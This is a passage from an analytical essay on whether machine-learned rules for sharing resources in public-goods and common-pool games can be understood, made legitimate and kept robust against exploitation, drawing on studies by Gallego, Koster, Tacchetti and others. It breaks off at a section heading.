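A language model can propose a rule in words or code, so people can read the rule directly. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses two language models without retraining either. One writes a program that controls the players of a game. The other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the first model's instructions, the feedback it receives and the ready-made functions it can use. After each revision, a test measures how well the players do, and the system keeps only changes that raise the score.

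One of the games, Cleanup, has ten players, a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. A player earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it cleans, so each player would prefer to pick apples while others clean.

Gallego ran the search with two scores. The first was efficiency, the total reward per step. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the players' program, efficiency rose from 1.93 under the hand-written set-up to about 3.2. The second was the reward of the worst-off player. When the search maximised this, the worst-off player ended with 290 points, compared with a loss of 84 to 99 under the hand-written set-up. Efficiency was only 1 per cent lower than when the search maximised efficiency alone, and equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) was 0.98 instead of 0.55.

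The difference came mainly from a rota. The instructions for the first model now included a formula that adds a player's number to the number of shifts already completed, divides by the number of players and takes the remainder. Suppose there are ten players, numbered 0 to 9, and each cleans when their remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Players 0, 1 and 2 clean in the first shift, players 9, 0 and 1 clean in the second, and after ten shifts everyone has cleaned three times. Claude added an explicit fairness device, usually a rota, in every run where the score was based on the worst-off player and in no run where it was based on efficiency, although its general instructions did not mention one.

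A simpler search, which could change only the written instructions, sometimes failed badly. In one case, where a different model wrote the program, all the players cleaned and none ate, and they all lost the same number of points.

However, a single program controls all ten of Gallego's players, so they don't face a true social dilemma. None of them can decide to skip its turn at the river and eat the apples that the others make possible. Gallego acknowledges this and describes the rota as a solution to a coordination problem. A test of whether it also solves the dilemma would need to give each player its own program and its own incentive to shirk, and the rule would need to include a way to detect shirking and respond to it.

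## Can people understand a learned rule, and what does simplicity cost?

Anyone could read Gallego's rota as soon as the language model wrote it. But HCRM and the learned common-pool rule are networks with thousands of adjustable values, and nobody can tell from those values what a player will receive. People can still come to understand such a rule, though understanding it can mean several things.

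An analyst may be able to describe the rule, for instance by graphing its payouts. A player may be able to predict roughly what she will get back before she decides how much to give. Someone may also tell her the rule's aim or how it works. None of these guarantees the others. A taxpayer can read the whole tax code and still be surprised by her bill, and knowing that the tax pays for schools won't help her calculate it.

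Players' ability to predict payouts matters most for cooperation, because a rule changes what players do only if they notice how it responds to them. Researchers also know least about this ability. In both of their studies, Koster and colleagues asked players for their impressions of the rules, but they describe no test of whether players could predict a payout.

### A rule without a memory

HCRM is easier to describe because Koster and colleagues gave it no memory, so only the current round affects its payouts. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player can give 0 to 10 coins and each tail player 0 to 4, which makes 11 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 combinations of contributions. An analyst can run all of them through the network and list the payouts. If the payouts in round 10 also depended on the nine earlier rounds, there would be 1,375¹⁰ possible histories, a number with 32 digits.

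A list of 1,375 payouts is complete but hard to learn from, so the team drew "beach plots", one for each set of endowments. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of their endowments that the tail players gave, and the vertical axis shows the same for the head player. Warmer colours show a larger share of the fund for the head player.

The hand-written rules show how to read such a plot. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player's share at four of its points would be:

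| Head player gives | Tail players give | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| Half | Everything | 25% | 29% | 14% |
| Everything | Half | 25% | 63% | 40% |
| Everything | Everything | 25% | 45% | 25% |

The strict egalitarian plot is a single colour. In the liberal egalitarian plot, the colour is constant along the diagonal, where everyone gives the same fraction, and changes on either side. HCRM broadly follows the liberal egalitarian pattern, except that the head player's share drops to almost nothing when she gives less than about half and the tail players give more.

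The plot has only two axes, although four people contribute. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues explain that they averaged over the tail players' contributions. The simplified version of HCRM described earlier, which counts any contribution below half the endowment as zero, shows what this leaves out. Suppose the head player gives 5 of her 10 coins and the tail players give 6 of their 12. The fund is 17.6 coins, and the game sits at the centre of the plot however the tail players divide those 6 coins among themselves:

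| Tail players give | Head player receives | Tail players receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4.4 | 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 5.9 | 11.7, 0, 0 |

Under liberal egalitarian sharing, the head player would receive 4.4 coins in both cases, so averaging would lose no information about her share. With HCRM's threshold, it matters who gave the coins, which the plot doesn't show. The plot also doesn't show how the tail players' part of the fund is divided among them, so a tail player can't use it to find out what will happen if she gives less than the other two.

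In the preprint, Koster and colleagues call HCRM about as complex as the hand-written rules. In the published version, they concede that it is more complex but say it can still be put into words. One could say that HCRM pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they give, but pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half while others give more. A player couldn't calculate her payout from this description, but she would know not to give just a token amount.

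The players saw no plot or description of the rules. After ten rounds with each referee, they said which one would be more transparent or predictable. They favoured HCRM over the rule trained on rational players and over strict egalitarian sharing. Koster and colleagues call the second preference "perhaps incongruous", since no rule is simpler than an equal split.

People may have credited the referee they liked with other virtues too, as their answers to this question correlated with their votes. But an equal split can also be hard for a player to predict. If everyone has 10 coins and she gives 4, she gets back anything from 1.6 to 13.6 coins, depending on the other three. Under HCRM, her payout depends more on her own actions. Players could have answered the question based on how easy the rule is to state or how easy their payout is to foresee. Researchers could measure how well players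 foresee their payouts by paying them to guess the amounts beforehand.

### A simple formula from a complex rule

The learned rule in the 2025 common-pool study has a memory, so no one can list everything it would do. Koster and colleagues studied its behaviour instead, for example by giving it false information about the size of the pool, and then wrote a simple rule that behaves similarly. Like the hand-written rules, this interpolating rule mixes equal and proportional offers, but *w*, the weight on equal sharing, now changes with *Rₜ*, the number of units in the pool:

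*w* = (*Rₜ*/200)ᵏ.

The exponent *k* sets how full the pool must be before the rule shares equally. When *k* is close to 0, offers are nearly equal at almost any pool size. When *k* is large, they are nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. The team tried 101 values, from about 0.007 to 148, in games with virtual players, and kept the one that gave the highest surplus, which was 22. The resulting rule makes these offers:

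| Units in the pool | Weight on equal sharing (*w*) | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 74.9 |

When the pool is three quarters full, sharing is therefore almost purely proportional. Until the pool reaches about 169 units, a player who returned nothing is offered less than one unit, which counts as exclusion.

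Koster and colleagues explain that sharing has to wait because the players it brings back would otherwise receive too little to take a proper part in the game. Suppose the pool holds 58.8 units, as it did after the sample round described earlier, in which two players returned nothing. With *k* = 1, each of those two would be offered 4.3 units. If they kept these and the other two players returned 80 per cent of their offers, the pool would shrink to 56 units. With *k* = 22, nearly everything would go to the two contributors, and the pool would grow to 66 units. Sharing early therefore delays the point at which the readmitted players could receive a useful amount.

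The formula also reproduces the learned rule's short exclusions. Suppose the pool is full, three players always return 80 per cent of their offers, and the fourth keeps all of her 50 units. The pool falls to 168, and she is offered only 0.9 units, which effectively excludes her. The others rebuild the pool to 187, and she is offered 11 units. If she now returns 80 per cent as well, the pool fills up and she is offered 50 again. Her exclusion ends because the pool has recovered rather than after a fixed number of rounds, and the formula uses no record of her behaviour before the previous round.

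The formula can't show how much of the learned rule's success came from adjusting to the pool and how much from readmitting people. In the formula, excluded players return through equal sharing when the pool is nearly full, so adjustment and readmission always occur together.

### Testing the formula on people

In Experiment 2 of the 2025 study, 40 groups of four played under each of three rules: the proportional rule, the interpolating rule and the first learned rule. In Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues compared the interpolating rule with the second, retrained version of the learned rule, using 80 groups for each. For each comparison, the table converts the test statistic, as before, into the chance that a random group under the first-named rule did better than a random group under the other.

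| Comparison | Higher surplus | Lower Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: interpolating against proportional | 66% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: interpolating against first learned rule | No reliable difference | 74% |
| Experiment 3: interpolating against retrained learned rule | 39% | 76% |

The comparison with the proportional rule isolates the effect of *w*, because the interpolating rule becomes the proportional rule if *w* is fixed at zero. Letting *w* rise as the pool fills was enough to increase the surplus, keep more players active and reduce inequality. Koster and colleagues conclude that the key feature of a successful rule is how equality varies with resources. This conclusion is well supported for this game, provided that "equality" includes letting excluded players back in.

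The formula shared the surplus more equally than either learned rule. It produced about as much total surplus as the first learned rule and somewhat less than the retrained one. Retraining may not explain that difference, because Experiment 2, which tested the first learned rule, was too small to rule out a similar gap. With 40 groups per rule, a difference is statistically significant only when one rule has about a 63 per cent chance of doing better. The retrained rule had a 61 per cent chance of doing better than the formula, so an equally large advantage for the first learned rule would probably have been missed. The study reports no experiment that directly compared the two learned rules with human players.

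Experiment 3 also gave the learned rule an advantage unrelated to complexity. The team had retrained the rule on better virtual players but kept the formula's exponent at 22, the value that had worked best with the old ones. Retuning the formula would have meant searching over a single number. Part of its deficit may therefore come from outdated tuning.

The formula's smaller surplus may also result from its greater equality. In simulations reported in their preprint, Koster and colleagues retrained the network with an added penalty for inequality. As they increased the penalty, both the Gini coefficient and the surplus fell. A complex rule would therefore also have to give up some surplus to become more equal. To measure how much surplus is lost to simplicity alone, one would have to compare the formula with a learned rule that produces the same inequality.

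### Why did players prefer the simple rule?

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated the rule, which the game called the "manager", by marking on a five-point scale how much they agreed with eight statements. These included that the manager's policy was fair, that it was easy to understand, and that they would like to play with this manager again. In Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues found that players rated the interpolating rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the learned rule. Players were also more willing to play again with the interpolating rule, even though groups under the learned rule earned more.

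No player compared the two rules, since each group played under only one of them. Players under the interpolating rule had read how it worked, that the manager would tend to give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small, whereas players under the learned rule had read only what the manager was aiming for, as in Experiment 4.

This makes the ratings hard to interpret. People unsurprisingly found a policy easier to understand when someone had described it to them, and an explanation could also make it seem fairer. When a player suddenly receives nothing, she can attribute it to a low pool if she knows the policy. If she knows only that the manager is meant to help everyone earn as much as possible, she may feel misled.

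But the players may have been responding to the rule itself. The learned rules sometimes excluded people right after a sizeable return, while the formula offers a player who made a tenth of the returns about a tenth of the pool when the pool is low. So players under the learned rule could have had good reason to call it unfair, regardless of what they had read.

The greater equality is another possible reason. The learned rule can produce a higher total surplus while leaving more players badly off, and the average rating counts every player equally. Suppose one group ends with 800, 700, 300 and 200 units and another with 475 each. The first group earned 100 more in total, but two of its four members would have been better off in the second.

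The surplus results are less likely to depend on the instructions. In Experiment 1, where nobody explained the rules, a randomly chosen group under the learned rule had a 71 per cent chance of a higher surplus than one under the proportional rule. In Experiment 2, where players under the proportional rule read how it worked, the chance was 69 per cent. Explaining the proportional rule did not noticeably narrow the gap, although the message about the manager's aim may have helped players under the learned rule by a similar amount.

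The explanation of the interpolating rule was also rather vague. A player given this explanation might well think that 150 units in a pool of 200 was "a lot" and expect the manager to give to everyone, but the manager would offer less than a tenth of a unit to a player who had returned nothing. Koster and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in the 2022 study. They note that people sometimes choose differently when they learn about something from a description instead of from experience, and that people's behaviour would probably depend on the exact description the researcher chose.

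### Separating the rule from the explanation

To separate these influences, researchers could have half the groups play under the interpolating rule and half under the learned rule. Within each half, some groups would read only about the manager's aim and others about how it adjusts to the pool. The existing description would be roughly true of either rule, because both share more equally as the pool fills. If the ratings depended on the text and not on the rule, the explanation would account for the preference. If the interpolating rule scored higher whichever text players read, they would be responding to something about the rule.

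Players could still be reacting to equality. To test this, more groups could play under a learned rule trained with the inequality penalty until its Gini coefficient matched the formula's. If players still preferred the formula, they would have to be reacting to something else, such as the exclusion of people who had just contributed.

The experiment should also measure how well players can predict the offers. Before some rounds, they could earn a small bonus for guessing the next offers to themselves and the others. This would show whether the explanation helped people predict the offers or only made them feel that they understood the rule. With 80 groups in each of the four main conditions, the experiment would need 1,280 people, about a quarter as many as took part in the 2025 study.

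### Does a simple rule have to perform worse?

Tacchetti and colleagues write that the greater expressiveness of networks often makes them harder to interpret, and that researchers should identify the problems where complex models are worth this drawback. A short formula may be able to express the best rule for a particular game, even though networks can represent rules that no short formula can.

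In the games tested so far, simple rules have done nearly as well as the learned ones. Liberal egalitarian sharing almost matched HCRM when endowments were unequal, the interpolating rule came close to the retrained network, and Oin and colleagues' distilled formula was more reliable than the designer it came from. Even the 2025 network's memory, the main obstacle to describing it, seems to have added little.

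These are all small games that a few numbers can describe completely. A tax system or a hospital waiting list has many more relevant details, and a short formula might have to ignore some that matter. The published evidence may also overrepresent successes, because researchers who fail to write a simple version of a learned rule are less likely to publish the attempt.

The network was useful even where a formula could replace it, because studying it gave Koster and colleagues the idea of changing the mixture of equal and proportional offers with the size of the pool. Their own mixtures had stayed fixed for a whole game. Once they had the idea, they needed only a simple search to find a good exponent, and anyone who had thought of it earlier could have skipped the network. Gallego's language models skipped it by writing readable code directly, although their rota never had to deal with players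 who could refuse to do their share.

If a formula works about as well as the network, a designer can use the formula instead. Running the network while publishing the formula as an explanation of it would mislead some of the people affected. For example, a player whom the network excluded after a large return would see from the formula that she should have received an offer.

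## What would make a machine-designed rule legitimate?

A rule is legitimate when its standing gives people reason to accept it, even if they dislike what it does to them. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still accept that the council had the right to set it. Legitimacy is different from popularity, and also from obedience, which heavy enough fines can produce by themselves. A player may understand a rule perfectly and still reasonably ask why she should go along with it, because the other three players outvoted her or researchers fixed the rule before she arrived.

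Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. A rule can have input legitimacy because of who took part in making it, throughput legitimacy because of how they made it and how fairly officials apply it, or output legitimacy because of what it achieves. A rule can have one kind without the others. For example, a village assembly may vote for an irrigation system that later runs out of water, which gives the system input legitimacy but not output legitimacy. The reverse is true of an excellent system that a colonial government builds without consulting farmers.

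### How the two studies measure up

The people who voted for HCRM in the voting study did not participate in designing it, because Koster and colleagues had frozen the network before they joined. Their ballot affected only which of two rules their own group would use for four more rounds. The pilot players had far more influence, because the network trained on imitations of their choices and on a formula based on their votes, but they did not decide what the researchers did with that information. HCMD-zero came closer to participation, because the votes in each cycle shaped the next version of the rule, although Tacchetti and colleagues explain that each version went to a new group of people.

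The common-pool study had no vote. The researchers chose total surplus as the goal, and players could only rate the result afterwards. They preferred the simple formula to the more productive network. Koster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that elite policymakers lean towards efficiency and average citizens towards equality. If so, maximizing total surplus alone is closer to what policymakers want than to what citizens want.

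Neither network's decisions depend on which seat a player occupies. In their preprint on HCRM, Koster and colleagues present this as a safeguard against policies such as never paying Player 2. HCRM also has no memory, which they say guards against tracking individual players. People likewise want laws to be general and not to single out individuals. The common-pool rule does have a memory, so a player may lose an offer because of something she did several rounds ago and have no way of finding out. Neither study let players ask for reasons or appeal, and in the voting study nobody had published the rules that applied to the players.

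The best argument for both learned rules is their results, but results alone do little to justify a rule to someone who did badly under it. For example, a player whom the network excluded just after a large return gains nothing from hearing that the average group earned more.

### The case for training on votes

Choosing a training score requires a judgment about what matters. *The AI Economist* multiplies equality by productivity, which implies how much output a society should give up for a more equal distribution. Koster and colleagues argue that the network should instead learn to satisfy voters rather than its makers, because researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population and people disagree about what is fair. Societies already settle such disagreements by voting.

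The argument for basing a rule on people's votes has some force. People often recognise an arrangement they like without being able to define it, and no one had to decide in advance that low contributors should get almost nothing. A vote also lets people object to consequences that a researcher's formula left out. But voters don't have to be impartial, and most players in the voting study chose the referee who paid them more. Adding up self-interested votes can produce a rule that benefits most people but is terrible for the rest.

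### When the majority gains at someone's expense

The rules from the voting study can show how the rule that wins a majority vote may differ from the one that produces the most total welfare. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the tail players always give everything under the first two rules below. Under the libertarian rule, the head player also gives everything, because she gets back 1.6 for each coin she gives. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, giving costs her money, and she settles on giving half. The last row shows an equal split after everyone has stopped contributing.

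| Rule | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 16.0 | 6.4 | 35.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.9 | 7.8 | 32.2 |
| Equal split, no contributions | 10.0 | 4.0 | 22.0 |

Three of the four players would choose the liberal egalitarian rule over the libertarian one. A designer who maximises the total would choose the libertarian rule, which produces 3 more coins a round. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but the libertarian rule leaves the head player with two and a half times as much as anyone else, and the other three worse off than under the liberal egalitarian rule.

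The score that trained HCRM falls between these two methods, because it adds up each virtual player's probability of voting for a rule. A player who gains little from a rule is only slightly more likely than not to vote for it, while one who loses heavily is almost certain to vote against it. Suppose that over ten rounds rule A pays each of the three tail players 1 coin more than rule B, and the head player 16 coins less. A simple majority would choose A. The voting formula gives each tail player a 59 per cent chance of voting for A and the head player a 10 per cent chance, for a total of 1.86 expected votes out of 4, so training would favour B.

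This protects the head player only while the tail players' gains are small. Compared with an indifferent player, she can take at most half a vote away from A. Once each tail player gains about 2 coins over the ten rounds, the three together add at least half a vote, so the score favours A however much the head player loses. After that, her main protection is that she can stop contributing, which is how the rule trained on rational players failed.

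A poor minority would have much less to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins and one has 2, and everyone contributes everything. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player 12.8 coins. If a rule paid the poor player nothing, she would presumably keep her 2 coins, the fund would shrink slightly, and each of the others would get 16. Three voters would gain 3.2 coins each, while she would fall from 12.8 to 2. Training a network to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule would reward it for finding a rule like this.

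Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They reply that this is less of a problem in their game because they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. This is partly reassuring, but the same choice means that their main experiments never put a poor player in the minority, where the danger is greatest.

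They also suggest changing the training score to protect minorities, much as laws do. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues mention hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, without recommending any. Somebody would have to choose the constraint, and even one that looks neutral can favor some players over others. For example, a rule that nobody may end a round with fewer coins than she started with would forbid the liberal egalitarian outcome in the table, where the head player drops from 10 coins to 8.9. It would still permit the exclusion of the poor player, who keeps her 2. Choosing a constraint would therefore bring back the value judgments that voting was meant to keep out of the researchers' hands.

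### Voters, options and ballots

Researchers also decide who votes. Tacchetti and colleagues say that anyone who trains a network on preferences must choose which groups to sample and how to combine their views. In the voting study, the voters were crowdworkers, and the mix of endowments the researchers gave them affected the outcome. HCRM would have lost to the liberal egalitarian rule if only the most unequal groups had voted.

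The researchers also chose the options. Players could pick one of two referees but couldn't propose a third. Koster and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method, because people keep some control over the machine by deciding which rivals it must beat. This is probably a form of control, but it belongs to the researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of relieving them of such choices.

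Both the 2022 study and the later review describe the vote as majoritarian, but the lottery that followed it gave even a lone dissenter some chance of getting her choice, which majority rule would not. With three or more options, there are more ways to count votes, such as the Borda count, which gives each option points according to how high each voter ranks it. Tacchetti and colleagues note that ranking-based systems can't rule out strategic voting without having other serious flaws, so there is no neutral default.

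Voting is also only part of democracy. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes neglects deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Players in the voting study voted right after playing under the second referee, without discussion, and some of what they lost by not talking can be worked out from the table. If all four gave everything, the fund would be 35.2 coins. A rule could then pay the head player 10.6 and each tail player 8.2, on the condition that the head player gave everything. All four would do better than under the liberal egalitarian rule that wins the vote, and the head player would have a reason to contribute. Players who could talk might well find that bargain, but they can't vote for it if it isn't on the ballot. A network can search for such a bargain, but it won't discover what the players would have said to each other about who deserves what.

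The review's suggested improvements include choosing stakeholders carefully, using machine learning to help select representatives without bias, and using language technology to help people deliberate. Other researchers have surveyed stakeholders about what an algorithm should consider when it matches donations to charities or ranks patients waiting for a kidney. Unlike the voting study, such surveys give people a say before training starts.

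### Does choosing a rule change how people behave?

If helping to choose a rule makes it legitimate in people's eyes, they might cooperate more under that rule than if someone had imposed it on them. This is hard to test, because groups that choose a rule differ from groups that reject it.

Suppose half of all people would vote for a policy that encourages cooperation. Under the policy, supporters cooperate 80 per cent of the time and opponents 40 per cent, whether it was imposed or voted in. If researchers impose it on everyone, cooperation averages 60 per cent. If groups of four vote, and those that adopt it have three supporters on average, cooperation in those groups averages 70 per cent. Voting appears to have added 10 points, but the difference arises only because the groups that adopted the policy contain more supporters.

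Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved this problem by randomizing whether a vote would count. Players in a prisoner's dilemma voted on a policy designed to encourage cooperation. In some groups the vote decided the matter, and in others a computer did. The researchers knew how people had voted even where the computer imposed the policy, so they could compare players who had voted the same way. The policy raised cooperation more when players had chosen it democratically, and Dal Bó and colleagues report that the difference remained after they controlled for how players had voted.

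*The Democracy Effect* uses a related method, which weights each type of voter by their share of the whole population rather than their share of the groups that adopted the policy. In the invented example, supporters and opponents would each count for half in both conditions, so cooperation would be 60 per cent in both and the false effect would disappear. Applying the method to the 2010 data confirms that voting had an effect. The same method shows no effect in a second experiment, in which people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

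The contrast between the two experiments may help explain the effect of voting. In a social dilemma, players learn from a vote for a cooperative policy that the others probably intend to cooperate, which gives reciprocators a reason to cooperate too. That information is useless in a task where people work for themselves. So voting may work by raising players' expectations of each other, without increasing their respect for the rule. A single null result can't settle this, but it is a reason not to treat every gain from voting as a gain from legitimacy.

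Letting people choose who enforces a rule may matter as well. In 2011 Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published a public goods experiment with Ugandan farmers, in which one monitor in each group could punish the others. Farmers cooperated more in groups that elected their monitor than in groups whose monitor was chosen by lottery. Groups were assigned to an election or a lottery at random, so the farmers in each were similar on average. But an election may pick a different sort of monitor than a lottery does, so a full explanation has to separate the effect of the monitor's qualities from the effect of being elected.

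*Strike one hundred to educate one* summarises evidence that punishment by a central authority is generally less effective than punishment by peers, but more effective if the group elected the authority. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give their power to punish to someone else, and groups sustained cooperation that ordinary peer punishment could not. Cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to those who were willing to. According to the review *Punishment*, punishment also promotes cooperation better when a group decides on it by consensus, possibly because people respect a joint decision or because being condemned by everyone is worse than being condemned by one person.

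All of these experiments involved policies that people could understand or enforcers they could choose. Voting may work less well when the rule is a neural network. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó reports that whether people vote for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand their situation. People who don't know how a rule works may reject it even if it is good, and if they approve it, the other players may learn little from the vote about what anyone intends to do.

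The voting study could have tested part of this, but Koster and colleagues analysed only the games before the vote, not the four rounds after it. In a group split two against two, the lottery was a coin toss, so half the players ended up by chance under a referee they had voted against. Comparing their contributions with those of the two players who got their way would give some evidence of whether losers accept the result.

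### When people know that a machine decides

Players in the voting study did not know that one referee was a machine. They saw only a letter, a symbol and a colour for each referee. Players in the common-pool study read about a field of flowers controlled by a "manager". The explanations that Koster and colleagues quote describe the manager's policy or aims but don't mention that a network might be making the offers.

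Not telling players that a machine designed the rule was sensible, because it kept opinions about computers from distorting the comparison between rules. But the votes and ratings are therefore not evidence that people accept a machine as rule-maker. Some players may have imagined a person behind the manager, and felt grateful or resentful in a way they wouldn't towards software. Telling them could have made the rule more or less popular. Some might have preferred a human referee, but Koster and colleagues also note that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans.

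*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. Most chose the algorithm, but participants rated human decisions more favourably. They tolerated decisions that departed from their own ideal of fairness if another recognisable ideal could explain them, but reacted badly to decisions that fitted no such ideal. This could be more of a problem for the common-pool network, which sometimes excluded people who had just returned a large amount, than for HCRM, which mostly follows a familiar principle.

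Researchers have also studied how people treat machines as fellow players. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and a bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the shared fund grew by half before being split equally. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

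The team expected people to contribute less alongside an AI, but found no such difference among 236 participants. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and a further test indicated that any true gap was smaller than 5 tokens either way. Five tokens is 5 per cent of the endowment, but about an eighth of a typical contribution of 40. The real margin may be wider, because the analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for how three people in a group influence one another.

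A more serious reason for caution is that contributions also didn't differ detectably between groups whose bot gave everything and groups whose bot gave nothing. If people hardly reacted to what the fourth player did, its label had little chance of affecting them. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that showing only totals obscured each player's behaviour, and they limit their conclusion to such settings. They contrast their result with an experiment in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less, unless players could both reward and punish each other.

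People may also mind a machine much more as a designer than as a partner, because a designer has power over them. The bot could at worst fail to contribute, whereas the common-pool network could cut off a player's income. To test this directly, researchers could have groups play under the same rule and tell some that economists wrote it and others that a machine learned it.

### Proposing a rule and enacting it

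In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He holds that these decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, however good the results. Algorithms can make both harder, even when they lead to better decisions.

Replacing a network with a formula answers only half of this objection, because people can understand a rule without having agreed to it. The interpolating rule for the common pool is easy to state, and the players who had read an explanation of it liked it, but they had no part in choosing it.

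Koster and colleagues reject what they call "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They describe their method as research into possible rules, and appeal to a traditional distinction between developing a policy and implementing it, with implementation left to elected representatives. In the preprint, they say that human policymakers should be the final judges of whether a rule is safe, viable, fair or effective. On this account, a learned rule is like an expert's proposal, and gets its legitimacy from the people who adopt it.

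This is a reasonable answer to Danaher, but choosing what to propose still gives someone some power. Suppose the four players in the earlier table currently have an equal split and nobody contributes. A libertarian proposal would beat it four votes to none, and a liberal egalitarian one would beat it three to one. Whoever chooses which proposal reaches the ballot decides whether the head player ends up with 16 coins or 8.9, and can truthfully say that the voters approved the result.

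The distinction between proposing a rule and adopting it is also clearer for formulas than for networks. A parliament can read a formula before adopting it, but adopting a network means approving all its future decisions, most of them in situations nobody has examined. In the experiments, the networks also applied the proposed rule every round, and no person approved the payouts. If officials can't judge a network for themselves, their approval may amount to trusting the people who trained it.

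### Appeals, amendments and repeal

After a rule is enacted, people still need some way to challenge it if it turns out badly. In the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied, most of the people affected by the rules had a say in changing them. Players in the two studies could contribute less, and those in the voting study could cast one ballot, but they couldn't change any part of a rule.

An independent body could resolve only part of an appeal against a single decision. Koster and colleagues note that the common-pool network always produces the same output from the same inputs, so a reviewer with the network and the game's records could rerun it and check that a player received the offer the rule prescribed. Deciding whether that offer was justified would be much harder. A judge can ask whether a decision serves the purpose of a law, but the only reason available for the network's decision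 to exclude someone is the calculation itself.

A network is also awkward to amend because, unlike a statute, it has no clause about exclusions that a legislature could delete. The designer could change the score and retrain the network, but this might alter payouts that nobody had complained about, and someone would have to test the new version on people. It would be simpler to leave the network alone and limit its output, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum offer to anyone who returned at least half of their last one. People could debate and vote on this guarantee without understanding the network, although the guarantee might make the pool less stable.

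Repealing a learned rule requires someone with the authority to switch it off and another rule to replace it. The obvious fallback for the common pool is equal sharing, but the pool nearly always collapsed under it. A group that has come to depend on a learned rule may therefore have the right to repeal it but no safe way to do so, unless it has worked out a tolerable alternative beforehand.

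## Would a learned rule survive exploitation and use outside the laboratory?

A group that depends on a learned rule needs it to keep working after people have had months to study it. Players in the experiments had less than an hour to do so, and they could gain little money by looking for the rule's weaknesses.

Learned rules have no equivalent of the short proof that honest bidding in a second-price auction is best for every possible buyer, including people the seller has never met. The proof assumes, among other things, that buyers act separately. If one buyer values a painting at 100 and her only rival values it at 80, she should pay 80, the second-highest bid, but she could instead pay the rival 20 to stay away and get the painting from the seller for nothing. Still, the seller knows which assumptions to check, while the designer of a learned rule has only a record of how the rule did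 with past players. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither the rules nor the process of training them comes with any guarantee against strategic players.

A designer can sometimes keep a proven guarantee and let a network learn the rest of the rule. One well-known family of auctions makes honest bidding the best choice but can collect more money than the organiser wants to keep. Tacchetti and colleagues describe networks that learn to return the excess without undermining honest bidding. Neither HCRM nor the learned common-pool rule has a proven guarantee of this kind.

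### Raiding a full pool

Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that someone could train a player to disrupt a rule like HCRM, much as researchers look for inputs that fool image-recognition systems. The attacker could use the designer's own method by freezing the rule, putting virtual players in three seats, and training a program in the fourth to raise its own earnings. Koster and colleagues describe no such test, though it would take few resources to run before any people played. The simulated workers discovered on their own that they could dodge taxes by earning unevenly.

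The interpolating rule is simple enough to check for exploits on paper. When the pool is full, it makes equal offers, however little anyone has just returned. A player could try to exploit this by keeping everything whenever the pool holds at least 195 of its 200 units, and otherwise returning the same share of her offer as the other three players.

Suppose the others always return 80 per cent. The pool is then full again three rounds after each raid, as in the earlier example of a short exclusion, and she can repeat the raid. She keeps about 53 units every three rounds, or 17.7 a round. The result is very different if the others return less:

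| Share the others return | Raider keeps per round | She would keep by matching the others |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 71.4% (five sevenths) | 50 once, then almost nothing | 14.3 |

The raid is profitable only if the other three players return well above the five sevenths needed to keep the pool steady. If they return exactly five sevenths, the pool stays at 150 units, where offers are almost purely proportional, so the raider remains excluded. By the fourth round she would have earned more by cooperating.

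She also risks making reciprocators return less, because the screen shows what every player returned and they can see her keep 50 units. A drop from 80 to 75 per cent is enough to turn her gain into a loss. But if her partners kept returning 80 per cent, she could do even better by never returning anything, which would earn her about 20 units a round.

Players under the interpolating rule had read that a manager with a large field would tend to give to everyone, "no matter how much or little they reinvested", which comes close to explaining how to exploit the rule. The rule still did well with 120 groups, so few players can have exploited it thoroughly, but each group played only one game. Experiment 4, which followed players over three games, did not include this rule.

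A designer could narrow the loophole by withholding the equal share from anyone who had just kept all of a large offer. Excluded players would still receive the share and be able to rejoin, because they had nothing to return. The present formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it is based on what players returned, not what they could have returned.

### Raiders who take turns

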